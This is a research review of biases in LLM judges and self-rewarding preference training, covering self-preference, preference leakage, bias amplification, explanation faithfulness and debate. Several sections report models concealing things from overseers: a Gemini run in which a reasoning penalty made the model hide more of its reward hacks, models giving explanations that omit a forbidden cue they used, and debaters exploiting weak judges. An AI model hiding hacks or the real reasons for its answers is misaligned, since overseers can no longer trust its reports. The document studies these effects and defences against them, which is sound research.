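*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared how models score their own and others' work when writing style is removed. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, 30 times, then scored their own and one another's selections from 1 to 7 without knowing which model had made them. Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points higher than the rest, but nearly all the other judges also rated them among the best. After adjusting for the quality of the selections and how harshly each judge scored, the average self-preference was 0.003 points.

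That figure leaves out two judges that gave almost everything the same score. With them included, it was 0.181. However, a further analysis that let the effect vary between judges found no significant average effect across all ten. Chae and colleagues cite Roytburg and colleagues (2026), who attribute about 90% of measured self-preference to judges' difficulty assessing hard questions.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. The biases Yang and colleagues measured are large for individual models but average only about 0.02 across all 20. A developer therefore has to test the particular judge rather than rely on the average. The story selections also contained no prose, so they could not show whether the judge prefers its own way of writing.

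In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues told the judges that a selection was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". Describing a selection as the judge's own raised its score by 0.43 points, whether or not that was true. In a replication with research proposals, the same description raised overall scores by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale but slightly lowered scores for feasibility. Developers can avoid this by leaving authorship out of the prompt, but that is harder when a model judges a rationale in the same conversation where it wrote the rationale.

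#### Can training remove it?

Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, tested whether different fine-tuning data would change the bias. They fine-tuned two Llama 3.1 models on a set of questions answered by people, by one Llama model or by several models. The fine-tuned models then judged summaries of 100 news articles by comparing them. The score is a judge's average preference for the Llama summaries minus its preference for the others, so zero means no preference.

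| Source of the fine-tuning answers | 8B judge | 70B judge |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.258 | 0.238 |
| One model | 0.193 | 0.122 to 0.179 |
| Several models | 0.159 | 0.115 to 0.126 |
| People | −0.013 | 0.060 |

Training on human answers removed the preference in the smaller judge and reduced it by three quarters in the larger one. But the score does not control for quality, so some of the original preference may have been deserved. After this training, the 8B judge also chose the summaries from every source almost exactly half the time, as it would if it could no longer tell good summaries from bad ones. The Llama summaries came from the models before fine-tuning, so each fine-tuned judge was rating an earlier version's work. The training was supervised fine-tuning, and DPO could have a different effect.

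### Preference leakage

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) showed in *Preference Leakage* that judges also favour text from models trained on the judges' own outputs. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, and trained a separate copy of a small student model on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the students against one another.

The leakage score compares how two judges rate their two students. If a student wins 62% of comparisons when judged by the model that taught it and 38% when judged by the other student's teacher, the score is 24%. A student that is simply better would win equally often with both judges, and the score would be zero. The effect depends on which models are compared. With Mistral 7B as the student, the average score over two benchmarks was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o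 and Llama.

For the GPT-4o and Gemini students, Li and colleagues also varied the relation between the judge and the model that wrote the training data:

| Writer of the student's training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's outputs | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| A close relative in the judge's family | 8.9% |
| A more distant relative in the judge's family | 2.8% |

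The preference weakened only slightly when there was an intermediate model between the judge and the student, but much more between models in the same family.

When asked to identify their students, the judges did about as well as guessing, although a small classifier trained for the task told the three students apart 82.4% of the time. In a later test with a newer Gemini judge, rewriting the responses to remove their distinctive style cut the GPT-4o and Gemini score from 17.5% to 9.0%. The preference therefore appears to depend partly on style, and hiding the author's name would not remove it.

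In one experiment, the students first learned from human-written answers, and the large models then supplied only preference labels on pairs of responses for DPO. The leakage score was 5.2%, compared with 23.6% when the students imitated the large models' text. A label can only favour what one of the candidates already contains, so it probably transmits less of the labeller's style than a full answer does. This result comes from one pair of students, and many developers use the same model to write responses and label them.

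### The self-rewarding loop

Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own text over text from other sources, has no direct effect when the judge wrote both rationales. If it adds two points to everything it wrote, it adds them to both scores, and the DPO loss depends only on the difference. But the judge can still favour some of its own samples over others for bad reasons, such as greater length or a style more typical of its own.

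Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, built an early and influential system in which one model wrote and judged all the candidates:

1. Fine-tune Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging. The judging examples were a model's own evaluations, kept only if their scores ranked the answers as people had.
2. Have a separate, fixed model write new prompts, and sample four responses to each from the model in training.
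3. Have the model in training score each response out of 5, with points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. Repeat this three times and average the scores.
4. Mark the highest-scoring response as chosen and the lowest-scoring as rejected, discard ties, and train the model on the pairs with DPO.
5. Return to step 2 with the new model as both writer and judge.

| | After fine-tuning | After one DPO round | After two DPO rounds |
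|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Judge's agreement with human rankings | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average response length | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |

The win rates are based on GPT-4's judgements, but the researchers' blind comparisons on 50 prompts also showed growing gains. The model became better at judging too, even though the loop gave it no new examples of judging. But most of its judging ability came from the seed data. Before it was trained on the 1,630 judging examples in that data, its agreement with human rankings was 65.1%.

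A model can improve this way because recognising a good answer may be easier than writing one at the first attempt. If one of four samples is good and the model can pick it out, training makes good samples more common. Yuan and colleagues concluded that the method mainly helped the model make better use of what it already knew. That would explain why the model did not improve at mathematics, since a model that cannot follow a proof will also struggle to grade one.

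### Later versions of the loop

Several successors tried to improve the judging. In meta-rewarding, which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2024, the model also evaluates its own judgements. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that meta-rewarding improved judgement agreement, but that existing self-rewarding methods still did poorly on mathematics.

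In Zhang and colleagues' method, the model judges one reasoning step at a time. It writes six candidates for the next step, compares them in pairs and counts each one's wins. The step with the most wins becomes the chosen response, the one with the fewest becomes the rejected response, and the solution continues from the chosen step. If all six tie, the method goes back a step. DPO then compares only the two candidate steps, given the same earlier reasoning, so the labels show where a solution went wrong.

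| Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks | Before the loop | After three DPO rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, whole responses judged | 51.9% | 53.1% |
| 7B, single steps judged | 51.3% | 55.7% |
| 72B, whole responses judged | 57.1% | 55.8% |
| 72B, single steps judged | 55.9% | 60.6% |

Step-wise judging did better than judging whole responses at both model sizes, but two of the six benchmarks appear to have only 30 and 40 questions. For the 7B model, six more correct answers on those two account for more than half of the average gain. On the much larger MATH benchmark, step-wise judging raised the 7B model's accuracy from 69.5% to 73.3%, while judging whole responses raised it from 69.0% to 70.2%. For the 72B model, the step-wise gain on MATH was only 1 point.

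Zhang and colleagues also relied heavily on outside models and data to start the step-wise loop. They selected its judging examples with a separate reward model, trained on an existing dataset of labelled reasoning steps, and had OpenAI's o1 write the judgements and explanations.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, did without a prompted judge. As the derivation of DPO shows, a trained model and its reference model together define a score for any response. At round t, Chen and colleagues score responses with

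r(x, y) = β · log( π_(t−1)(y | x) / π_(t−2)(y | x) )

where π_(t−1) is the current model and π_(t−2) is the one before it. The response that the last round of training made relatively more likely gets the higher score. They sample 16 responses to each prompt, pair the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring, and train again.

The length-adjusted win rate of a Llama 3 8B model on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 18.2% to 27.6% after two rounds. When the model was instead prompted to act as the judge, the win rate reached 21.8%. The 27.6% depends on two corrections described below, and Chen and colleagues saw no continuous improvement beyond three rounds. The first scores come from a model trained on UltraFeedback, which was labeled by another language model, so the loop extends an outside judge's preferences to new responses.

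### How a shared error grows

Suppose that 20% of a model's rationales skip a necessary step but sound confident, and that the model, as judge, scores them too high by a small amount b. Under the formula for the best new model, this multiplies the odds of such a rationale by exp(b / β). If b / β is 0.5, the odds grow by a factor of 1.65 each round, and the share of flawed rationales rises from 20% to 29%, 40% and 53% after one, two and three rounds. If training also makes the judge penalize skipped steps less, the share grows faster.

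The growth depends on several conditions, and it slows or stops if one of them fails:

- The judge overrates the flaw on balance. If it deducts at least as much for the missing step as it adds for the confident tone, the flaw does not spread.
- The candidates differ. If all of them skip the step, the labels cannot reward skipping it, though they cannot correct it either.
- Each round uses the previous model as its reference. With the original model as the reference throughout and the same scores, the best solution stays at 29% however many rounds follow.
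- The error is systematic. Random errors largely average out.
- No outside information corrects the labels. An answer key or some trusted pairs in every round could reverse the trend.

Length is the best-documented example. The responses of the self-rewarding model more than doubled in length over two rounds, which Yuan and colleagues noted might have contributed to its win rates. Chen and colleagues measured the problem in the pairs themselves, where the chosen responses were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. They corrected for this by subtracting a penalty for length from each score, adjusted until chosen and rejected responses were about equally long. They also replaced half of the new pairs with ones from the original dataset. The table shows the effect of each correction on the model Zephyr 7B after one round:

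| Training pairs | Raw win rate | Length-adjusted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 10.7% | 12.7% |
| New pairs, no correction | 15.4% | 13.3% |
| New pairs with length penalty | 19.3% | 18.9% |
| Half original pairs, no penalty | 19.1% | 15.9% |
| Half original pairs, with penalty | 17.7% | 19.0% |

Without correction, the raw win rate rose by nearly 5 points but the length-adjusted win rate rose by less than 1, so most of the apparent improvement came from length. The length penalty fixed this because Chen and colleagues already suspected length and a program can count characters. A tendency to skip steps or cite the wrong cause would be much harder to correct for.

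### What the theoretical guarantees cover

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, proved that a self-rewarding loop can overcome a poor start. Their reward is the model's own log-probability for a response,

r_t(x, y) = log π_t(y | x)

and not a score that the model writes when prompted to judge. Putting this reward into the formula for the best new model gives

π_(t+1)(y | x) ∝ π_t(y | x)^(1 + 1/β)

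so each round makes likely responses more likely and unlikely ones less so. If β is 1 and a model divides its probability between two rationales as 0.6 and 0.4, the first one rises to 0.69, 0.84 and 0.96 over three rounds.

The main theorem concerns the response that the final model finds most likely. Up to logarithmic factors, the share of prompts on which that response has a probability of 1 − δ or less is at most of the order

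1 / (γ δ √n) · [ 1 / √c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2) ]

Here n is the number of training pairs per round and T the number of rounds. The quantity κ₀ is the average, over prompts, of 1 divided by the probability the starting model gives its most likely response, so it equals 100 if that probability is always 0.01. The constant c is the lowest probability that the most likely response has on any prompt in any round, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between that response and the second most likely one.

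The term with κ₀ shrinks exponentially as T grows, so an unconfident starting model does little lasting harm. But Fu and colleagues also proved that in hard cases, a model trained for only one round must fail on a share of prompts of the order √(κ₀ / n), again up to logarithmic factors.

The bound does not depend on correctness. If the rationale with probability 0.6 is unsound, the theorem still holds and the model becomes almost certain of an unsound rationale. The result protects against a lack of confidence but does not stop a confident bias from growing, although Fu and colleagues describe it as a safeguard against a flawed model amplifying its own biases.

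This kind of sharpening can still be valuable. Fu and colleagues point to experiments in which log-probability rewards beat trained reward models on reasoning tasks. Suppose a model writes the sound rationale with probability 0.6 on 80% of prompts and 0.4 on the rest. Its rationales are sound 56% of the time at first, and that share approaches 80% after enough rounds. But by then the model almost never writes the sound rationale on the other 20% of prompts, so later rounds have little chance of recovering it.

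The theorem doesn't explain the gains of the original self-rewarding model either. Every extra token lowers a text's log-probability, so rewarding log-probability tends to favour short responses. That model's responses became much longer, so its prompted judge must have been rewarding something else. The theory doesn't cover this effect because it assumes all responses have the same length.

### When a bias comes with quality

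An unrelated labeller would not share the writer's errors, but the writer would still influence the labels because it supplies the candidates. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) studies what happens when a model's better responses also contain an unwanted bias. The labeller picks these responses for their quality, but the label does not record the reason, so training reinforces both the quality and the bias. Despite the paper's title, the model does not have to intend this or know that it is in training.

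To test the mechanism, Hahm and colleagues trained a model to write good responses that overused a certain word and poorer ones that did not. After DPO on pairs labelled by GPT-4.1, the share of responses containing the word rose from about a fifth to nearly all. GPT-4.1 did not favour the word itself, since it chose the response without it 79.4% of the time when two responses were otherwise similar. Human labellers also mostly chose the responses that overused the word, because those were better.

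Other biases, including the promotion of brands and political views, also became more common when the researchers sampled several responses and kept the one a reward model scored highest. The overused word became more common even with independent reward models that did not favour it. When the biased and unbiased responses were equally good, the bias did not grow. Existing methods for making reward models more robust either failed to stop the growth or lost much of the improvement in quality. Hahm and colleagues leave open whether such a link between bias and quality arises in ordinary training.

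The link between how well a rationale is written and which reason it cites could arise without any intent to mislead. A bank's model might write clear, well-organised refusals when it cites an applicant's debts and clumsy ones when it cites the postcode, because its training data contained many more explanations of the first kind. A careful labeller with no connection to the model would choose the debt rationales for their clarity. Training would then make the model cite debts more often, including when the postcode decided the outcome.

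## What happens to explanations when labels come from reading the text

A labeller that sees only the text may reward a model for leaving the real reason out of its explanation. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, tested this with two tasks in which the prompt contains a helpful cue and an instruction not to use it. If the model uses the cue anyway, the labeller can see the violation when the explanation admits it, but otherwise sees a good answer with an explanation that appears to follow the instruction.

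They first checked that a reward model creates this incentive. For 200 mathematics problems, they had a language model write a wrong answer, a right answer that admitted using the cue, and a right answer that did not mention it. When the prompt did not forbid the cue, the reward model scored both right answers highly. When the prompt forbade the cue, the score fell for the answer that admitted using it and stayed high for the one that did not mention it.

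### Two tasks with a forbidden cue

In the Math Book task, the model answers a multiple-choice algebra problem. The prompt also contains a "math book" of three problems. Two of these have solutions, including the one the model has to solve. The prompt tells the model not to use the solutions.

In BiasQA, the model fills a gap in a sentence with a male or female pronoun. For example, it chooses between "his" and "her" in a sentence about a client who has heard good things about a toolmaker's service. The cue is the profession, and the prompt asks for an unbiased answer that does not rely on stereotypes.

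Ferreira and colleagues ran a counterfactual test of whether a model uses the cue. They replaced the solution with one for an unrelated problem, or the profession with a neutral word such as "person", and compared the resulting change in the answers with the acknowledgement rate, the share of responses whose explanation mentions the cue. Llama 3.3 70B judged whether each response acknowledged the cue. In a manual check, it was right about 95% of Math Book responses but only 79% of BiasQA responses, where it tended to find acknowledgements that were not there.

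The main model, Llama 3.1 8B, already broke the rule before preference training. It solved 74.8% of the test problems when the prompt included the solution and 56.7% when it didn't, but mentioned the solution in only 1.6% of its responses. The experiments therefore test whether the labels make an existing problem worse.

### Choosing the best of sixteen responses

Ferreira and colleagues first used a reward model to select responses, without training the language model. They sampled 16 responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score, which shows what the reward model gives high scores to. The table gives results for the larger of their two reward models, which has 27 billion parameters.

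| | Math Book: right answers | Math Book: acknowledged | BiasQA: stereotyped answers | BiasQA: acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One response, with cue | 75.2% | 2.7% | 56.7% | 23.3% |
| Best of 16, with cue | 93.6% | 1.7% | 72.4% | 30.3% |
| One response, without cue | 56.4% | 0.1% | 49.1% | 9.8% |
| Best of 16, without cue | 78.6% | 0.0% | 51.5% | 8.1% |

On Math Book, accuracy rose by 18 points while acknowledgement fell. Ferreira and colleagues see this as an increased potential for deceptive responses, but I think most of the rise came from the reward model being good at recognising right answers. Selection raised accuracy by 22 points even without the solution in the prompt, and the advantage from having the solution shrank from 18.8 to 15.0 points. The drop in acknowledgement, from 2.7% to 1.7%, is close to the variation between repeated runs.

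The BiasQA result is more convincing. Selection raised the share of stereotyped answers by nearly 16 points when the profession was given, but barely changed it when the profession was missing. The effect of the profession grew from 7.6 to 20.9 points, while acknowledgement of it rose by only 7 points. So the reward model favoured answers that relied on the profession, and many of their explanations did not mention it.

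### Training on the reward model's labels

For DPO, Ferreira and colleagues sampled ten responses to each training prompt and ranked them with the reward model. The top response became the chosen one if it gave a valid answer, and the bottom response became the rejected one. They did this separately with the larger reward model and with a smaller one of 8 billion parameters. They tested each trained model with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, and with a majority vote over 16 samples.

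An explanation counted as unfaithful if the model gave the answer that the cue pointed to, the explanation did not mention the cue, and the model did not give that answer once the cue was removed. With the larger reward model, the share of unfaithful BiasQA explanations rose from 13.7% to 20.8% under greedy decoding and from 14.1% to 25.0% under majority voting. With the smaller one, the share barely changed under greedy decoding, from 13.7% to 13.2%, and fell from 14.1% to 9.8% under majority voting.

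On Math Book, both reward models made little difference under greedy decoding, with increases of 0.9 and 2.4 points. Under majority voting, the share rose from 27.2% to about 34% with either model.

These counts include some answers that changed for reasons unrelated to the cue. Before DPO, greedy answers on BiasQA were stereotyped only 4.8 percentage points more often with the profession than without it. If 13.7% of answers became stereotyped when the profession was present, at least 8.9% must have changed in the opposite direction. Some of these changes probably came from small differences in wording, which can change a close decision in either direction.

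The cue's overall effect is a useful check for noise because changes in opposite directions cancel out. With the larger reward model, the profession's effect on greedy answers grew from 4.8 to 17.6 points, so that increase is not just noise. With the smaller one, the effect grew to 7.9 points on greedy answers but shrank from 10.5 to 8.0 under majority voting. On Math Book, the solution's effect on greedy answers grew from 18.1 points to 22.8 with the smaller reward model and 23.9 with the larger. For Llama 3.2 3B, a weaker model, it grew from 7.9 points to 24.4 and 26.2, respectively.

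Labels based on the text can therefore make explanations less faithful, to a degree that depends on the task and on what the reward model scores highly. The two reward models came from the same developer and were trained on similar preference data, yet they had opposite effects on BiasQA under majority voting.

### Telling the reward model about the cue

Ferreira and colleagues address this by giving the reward model the result of a counterfactual test. For each candidate response, they also sample a response to the prompt without the cue. If the comparison suggests that the model relied on the cue, they add an admission to the reward model's input. For Math Book, the added sentence is "I acknowledge that I used the SOLUTIONS part of the MATH BOOK." The reward model already gives lower scores to responses with such admissions, so it needs no further training.

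They tried two rules for adding the sentence:

- Any change: add it whenever the two answers differ.
- Lost cued answer: add it only if the model gave the answer that the cue pointed to, and gave a different one without the cue.

The first rule needs no answer key, but it is noisier. Suppose the model gets a problem right 60% of the time and the solution has no effect. One response will be right and the other wrong in 48% of cases, so the first rule will wrongly flag at least 48% of responses. The second rule will flag only the 24% in which the original response is right and the other is wrong.

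The table shows the percentage of unfaithful explanations after DPO with each kind of label:

| Task and decoding | Reward model | Before DPO | Text only | Any change | Lost cued answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math Book, greedy | 8B | 24.8 | 25.7 | 24.5 | 22.8 |
| Math Book, majority | 8B | 27.2 | 34.0 | 33.6 | 31.6 |
| BiasQA, greedy | 8B | 13.7 | 13.2 | 8.0 | 7.4 |
| BiasQA, majority | 8B | 14.1 | 9.8 | 2.4 | 3.9 |
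| Math Book, greedy | 27B | 24.8 | 27.2 | 28.3 | 23.6 |
| Math Book, majority | 27B | 27.2 | 33.9 | 35.2 | 32.5 |
| BiasQA, greedy | 27B | 13.7 | 20.8 | 10.7 | 12.3 |
| BiasQA, majority | 27B | 14.1 | 25.0 | 7.5 | 11.7 |

On BiasQA, both rules reduced the share of unfaithful explanations to below its level before DPO, with either reward model. On Math Book, the improvements were small, and with the larger reward model the first rule gave slightly worse results than labels based on the text alone. Under majority voting, every model trained on Math Book still gave more unfaithful explanations than before DPO.

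One likely reason is that the reward model gives more weight to right answers than to obedience. In the initial check, right answers scored higher than wrong ones even with an admission of using the solution. A flagged right answer can therefore be chosen over an unflagged wrong one. BiasQA has no right answer to offset the penalty.

The test result matters, not just the added sentence. When Ferreira and colleagues added the sentence to all 16 candidates, selection still favoured answers that relied on the cue. When they used the second rule, the cue's effect on the selected answers fell by 41% for Math Book and 71% for BiasQA.

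However, the remedy does not directly reward honesty, because it adds the sentence to every response that fails the test, including those that already admit using the cue. This removes much of the advantage of hiding the cue's use, but the simplest way for the model to avoid the penalty is to stop using the cue. Even so, models usually acknowledged the cue more often than after DPO on ordinary labels. With the larger reward model on BiasQA, for example, the acknowledgement rate with greedy decoding rose from 25.8% to 31.2% under the first rule and 29.5% under the second.

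The main obstacle to wider use is that someone must know which cue to remove. A bank that had never suspected its model of using postcodes would not test for them, and the debt rationale would keep its high score. Ferreira and colleagues suggest having a language model check the prompt for protected attributes on a list and rewrite it without them, but someone still has to write the list. In a preliminary test, they gave the models trained on Math Book 300 software questions in the same format. The solution's influence was lower with the second rule than with ordinary labels in three of four comparisons, but the differences were small and acknowledgement stayed about the same.

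The reward model still chooses the winner in this method, whereas other researchers rank the pairs by a measured faithfulness score.

### A penalty on written reasoning

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a similar problem at Google. During one training run, a penalty for reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task as intended) accidentally applied to what the model wrote in its chain of thought.

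Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes details of a small training run from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was not part of any production model. During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

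The 61% drop in hacking-related words does not mean that the model admitted 61% fewer hacks. Suppose the number of hacks rose by 26%, as the associated features did. For every 100 hacks at the start, there would be 126 at the end. Hacks the model didn't mention would increase from 11 to 46, while those it did mention would fall only from 89 to 80, or about 10%.

Google also examined a comparable run in which the grader could not see the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is evidence that the penalty caused the decline. Dragan and Popa cite this as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

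Google's experiment did not use DPO on preference pairs, and its penalty specifically targeted shortcuts. The reward models in the Math Book and BiasQA experiments scored whole responses for general quality, and marked down admissions of using the cue because the prompt forbade it. Explanations from Google's model mentioned 89% of its hacks at first, so that rate had plenty of room to fall. Explanations from Llama 3.1 8B hardly ever mentioned the Math Book solutions, so their rate could barely fall. Google's result is therefore better evidence that training can make a model hide something it used to disclose, while the experiments with removable cues give a better measure of what influenced each answer.

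### Adding an opponent

Labels from a judge that reads only the text can also improve what a model writes, as an experiment with debate showed. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained Llama 3 8B to argue about short stories. Two copies of the model debated a question about a story, one defending the right answer and the other a wrong one. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo trained on human verdicts. It saw only the debaters' speeches, including the passages they quoted from the story, and gave its confidence in each answer.

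To make preference pairs, the researchers had a debater write two speeches for the same side at the same point in the debate. They continued the debate from each speech and scored it by the judge's average confidence in that side at the end. Arnesen and colleagues also kept the size of the difference, which ordinary DPO ignores, by training towards the preference

P(speech 1 beats speech 2) = σ(7 · (confidence after speech 1 − confidence after speech 2))

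Confidences of 0.8 and 0.7 give a target of 0.67, while 0.9 and 0.3 give 0.99. Near-ties therefore have less influence than they would in ordinary DPO. Training also included a small term to keep the better speech likely. After one round of training, the models trained on graded preferences beat the one trained with ordinary DPO.

The labels rewarded winning, and the debaters practised both sides of every question, so half of the pairs taught the model to argue better for a wrong answer. Even so, the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points as training raised the debaters' win rate against other versions of the model from 31% to 67%.

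#### One-sided persuasion

Arnesen and colleagues compared debate with "consultancy", in which a model tries to persuade the judge of an assigned answer with no opponent. Consultancy is closer to the way rationales are usually labelled, since nobody argues for the alternative. Training the consultants raised the share of cases in which the judge sided with them from 36% to 50%, but did not make the judge more accurate.

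Because the consultants defended the right answer half the time, one can estimate the effect of this extra persuasiveness. The judge's accuracy averaged 68% over the training period. If it was 68% both before and after training, the consultants became more convincing whether or not they were right, raising the share of right answers the judge accepted from 54% to 68% and the share of wrong ones from 18% to 32%.

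Two further versions used the same consultants but gave the judge arguments for both answers. The table shows average accuracy over the course of training:

| Format | What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One side | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Each side separately, with the scores averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both sides together, written without seeing each other | 75% |
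| Debate | Both sides together, with a chance to reply | 77% |

Hearing both sides accounted for seven points of the nine-point accuracy gap between single consultancy and debate. Replies seem to have contributed little, because one-turn debates, in which neither side could respond to the other, gave equally accurate verdicts.

The opponent may matter more during training, because it changes which speeches win. An unsupported claim can persuade a judge that has nothing to compare it with, but it looks weak next to a speech full of quotations. After training, the debaters quoted 96% more words from the story. The consultants used 70% fewer quotes, although that trend was barely significant, and 98% of the quoted material in their second speeches repeated quotes from their first.

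The debaters' skills also carried over to another judge. Across training checkpoints, their win rates with the trained judge and with an untrained GPT-4o correlated at 0.98. For consultants the correlation was 0.51, so they may have learned tricks that worked mainly on the judge that labelled their speeches.

#### What debate could do for rationales

The experiment measured whether the judge picked the right answer, not whether the debaters' speeches were faithful. The researchers assigned the debaters their answers, so the speeches did not describe how the debaters had reached them. But the debaters could read the story and the judge could not, which suggests that an opponent might help with faithfulness by having information the judge lacks. In the loan case, an opponent could point out that the model approved the same applicant at another postcode, but only if the opponent had access to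 the reruns.

Arnesen and colleagues note that earlier debate experiments with people often found no benefit, and that tests with language models found clearer gains on reading comprehension than on other tasks. A stronger debater might also win with an argument too long and complicated for its opponent to refute simply.

Later research supports debate as a training method but has not solved the problem of weak judges. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) compared debate with ordinary training on AI feedback and reports the reduction named in its title, but it leaves judges that debaters can exploit and tasks with no automatic check for further work. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) builds on Arnesen and colleagues' code to study judges weaker than the models they reward.

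*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes an experiment by Wells and colleagues in which reinforcement learning with a weaker judge improved accuracy on mathematical reasoning but taught the debaters to exploit the judge. It also cites an analysis by Voudouris and colleagues, who showed that a dishonest debater can win when the judge's errors are systematic. A panel of different judges might reduce that risk.

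## Training on measured faithfulness

Ferreira and colleagues gave their reward model the result of a counterfactual test, but the reward model still picked the preferred rationale. A developer can also label pairs using only a faithfulness score computed from the language model, without a reader's judgement. These labels could favour the postcode rationale over the debt rationale, although a careful reader would not. However, the labels are only as reliable as the measurement, and the available measurements often disagree.

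### Comparing the influences on an answer and its explanation

Admoni and colleagues made such labels for explanations that a model writes after answering a multiple-choice question:

1. The model answers the question.
2. An attribution method estimates how much each token of the question contributed to the probability of that answer. The resulting list of numbers is the answer's attribution vector.
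3. The model writes five explanations of its answer, and the same method produces an attribution vector for each.
4. A program compares each explanation's vector with the answer's vector.
5. The explanation with the closest match becomes the chosen response and the one with the worst match becomes the rejected response. DPO then trains the model on the pairs.

Their main attribution method, LIME, blanks out random sets of tokens, records how the probability changes, and fits a simple linear model to the results. One question takes about 3,000 runs, with 500 variations for each of six vectors. They also used layer integrated gradients (LIG), which adds up the output's sensitivity to each token as the input moves from a blank baseline to the real text. Their collection, the Post-hoc Self-Consistency Bank, covers over 85,000 answers and 428,000 explanations.

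To compare two vectors, they rank the tokens by importance in each and calculate the Spearman correlation,

correlation = 1 − 6 · (sum of squared rank differences) / (m · (m² − 1))

where m is the number of tokens. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. Suppose the loan application had just five parts, and their influence on the refusal, from most to least, was postcode, debts, income, job, missed payments. If the order for one explanation is debts, income, job, missed payments, postcode, the squared differences add up to 20 and the correlation is 1 − 120/120 = 0. If the order for another is postcode, income, debts, missed payments, job, the sum is 4 and the correlation is 0.8, so the second explanation wins.

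The vectors describe what made the model write an explanation, and the explanation may not mention it. If the postcode prompted both the refusal and a story about debts, the story could score well without naming the postcode. For this reason, Admoni and colleagues call the property self-consistency.

The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on ECQA, a set of common-sense questions, using LIME. Correlations are multiplied by 100.

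| Model that answers | Model that explains | Accuracy | Worst of five | Mean | Best of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Untrained | 70.34% | 5.00 | 18.22 | 31.30 |
| Untrained | After DPO | 70.34% | 7.20 | 20.22 | 32.86 |
| After DPO | After DPO | 69.70% | 7.86 | 20.58 | 33.45 |
| After fine-tuning on chosen explanations | The same | 71.53% | −3.46 | 10.68 | 24.47 |

DPO raised the mean by 2.4 points, a small part of the 26 points that separated the best and worst explanations before training. Measuring five explanations from the untrained model and keeping the best would give 31.30, but it would take 3,000 runs per question. Some of the spread may be noise in LIME's estimates, which no model could learn to predict. The β of 5.13 used for this model probably also limited the change, because at that value a log-ratio difference of 0.43 is enough for a modelled preference of 0.90.

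Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen explanations alone lowered the mean to 10.68. Admoni and colleagues conclude that the contrast with rejected explanations is essential. That would explain why fine-tuning did not help, but not why it made the explanations so much less consistent. Fine-tuning also worked well in some of the experiments described below.

They also tried the method on Qwen2.5-7B and report the same trends, but the results are better described as no improvement. The worst-case correlation rose from 10.83 to 10.87 and the best from 36.98 to 37.02, while the median fell from 24.16 to 23.24. The evidence for the method therefore comes from two Llama models.

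### Changing the attribution method

Tests with a different attribution method mostly showed no improvement from DPO, which suggests that the models did not learn to explain themselves more consistently in general. When Admoni and colleagues trained on ECQA with LIG labels and tested with LIME, the mean correlation went from 17.68 to 17.73 for the 8B model and from 19.36 to 19.23 for a 3B model, with margins of error of about 0.5.

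They say this is because each method captures a different notion of importance. On 10,880 ECQA questions, LIME and LIG picked the same best explanation about 20% of the time, and their top threes overlapped by about 60%. Two unrelated rankings of five items would agree just as much by chance, sharing a first choice 20% of the time and overlapping by 60% in their top threes on average, although Admoni and colleagues call this moderate agreement. A developer who switched from LIME to LIG would therefore be training on nearly unrelated labels under the same name.

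Admoni and colleagues reply that the gains are not artefacts of one attribution method, because cosine similarity, which they did not train on, also improved. Cosine similarity compares the sizes of the numbers in two vectors as well as their order. They argue that exploiting noise in the method would have lowered it. But cosine similarity and the score they trained on use the same attribution vectors. If LIME overrates words near the end of a question, for instance, a model whose explanations depend more on those words could improve on both scores. The gain they cite, of up to 92.8%, is an increase in cosine similarity from about 0.011 to 0.021, where the maximum is 1. The test with a second attribution method is more informative, and it showed almost no transfer.

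Three graduate students also rated 80 explanations for plausibility on a three-point scale. The average was 2.92 before DPO and 2.88 after. A serious loss of readability is therefore unlikely, but nearly all the explanations scored close to the maximum, which left little room to detect an improvement. Admoni and colleagues present the ratings only as a check on surface quality.

### Building an explanation from the measurement

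Choosing among samples cannot help if all five explanations are poor. Doi and colleagues instead used the measurement to write the training examples. For each text a model classified, they blanked out one word at a time and found the word whose removal most reduced the probability of the model's answer. They used this word to write explanations in three styles: naming the word, copying the text with the word blanked out, and replacing the word so that the text should get a different answer. For "I hate waking up early", the three would be "hate", "I [REDACTED] waking up early" and "I love waking up early".

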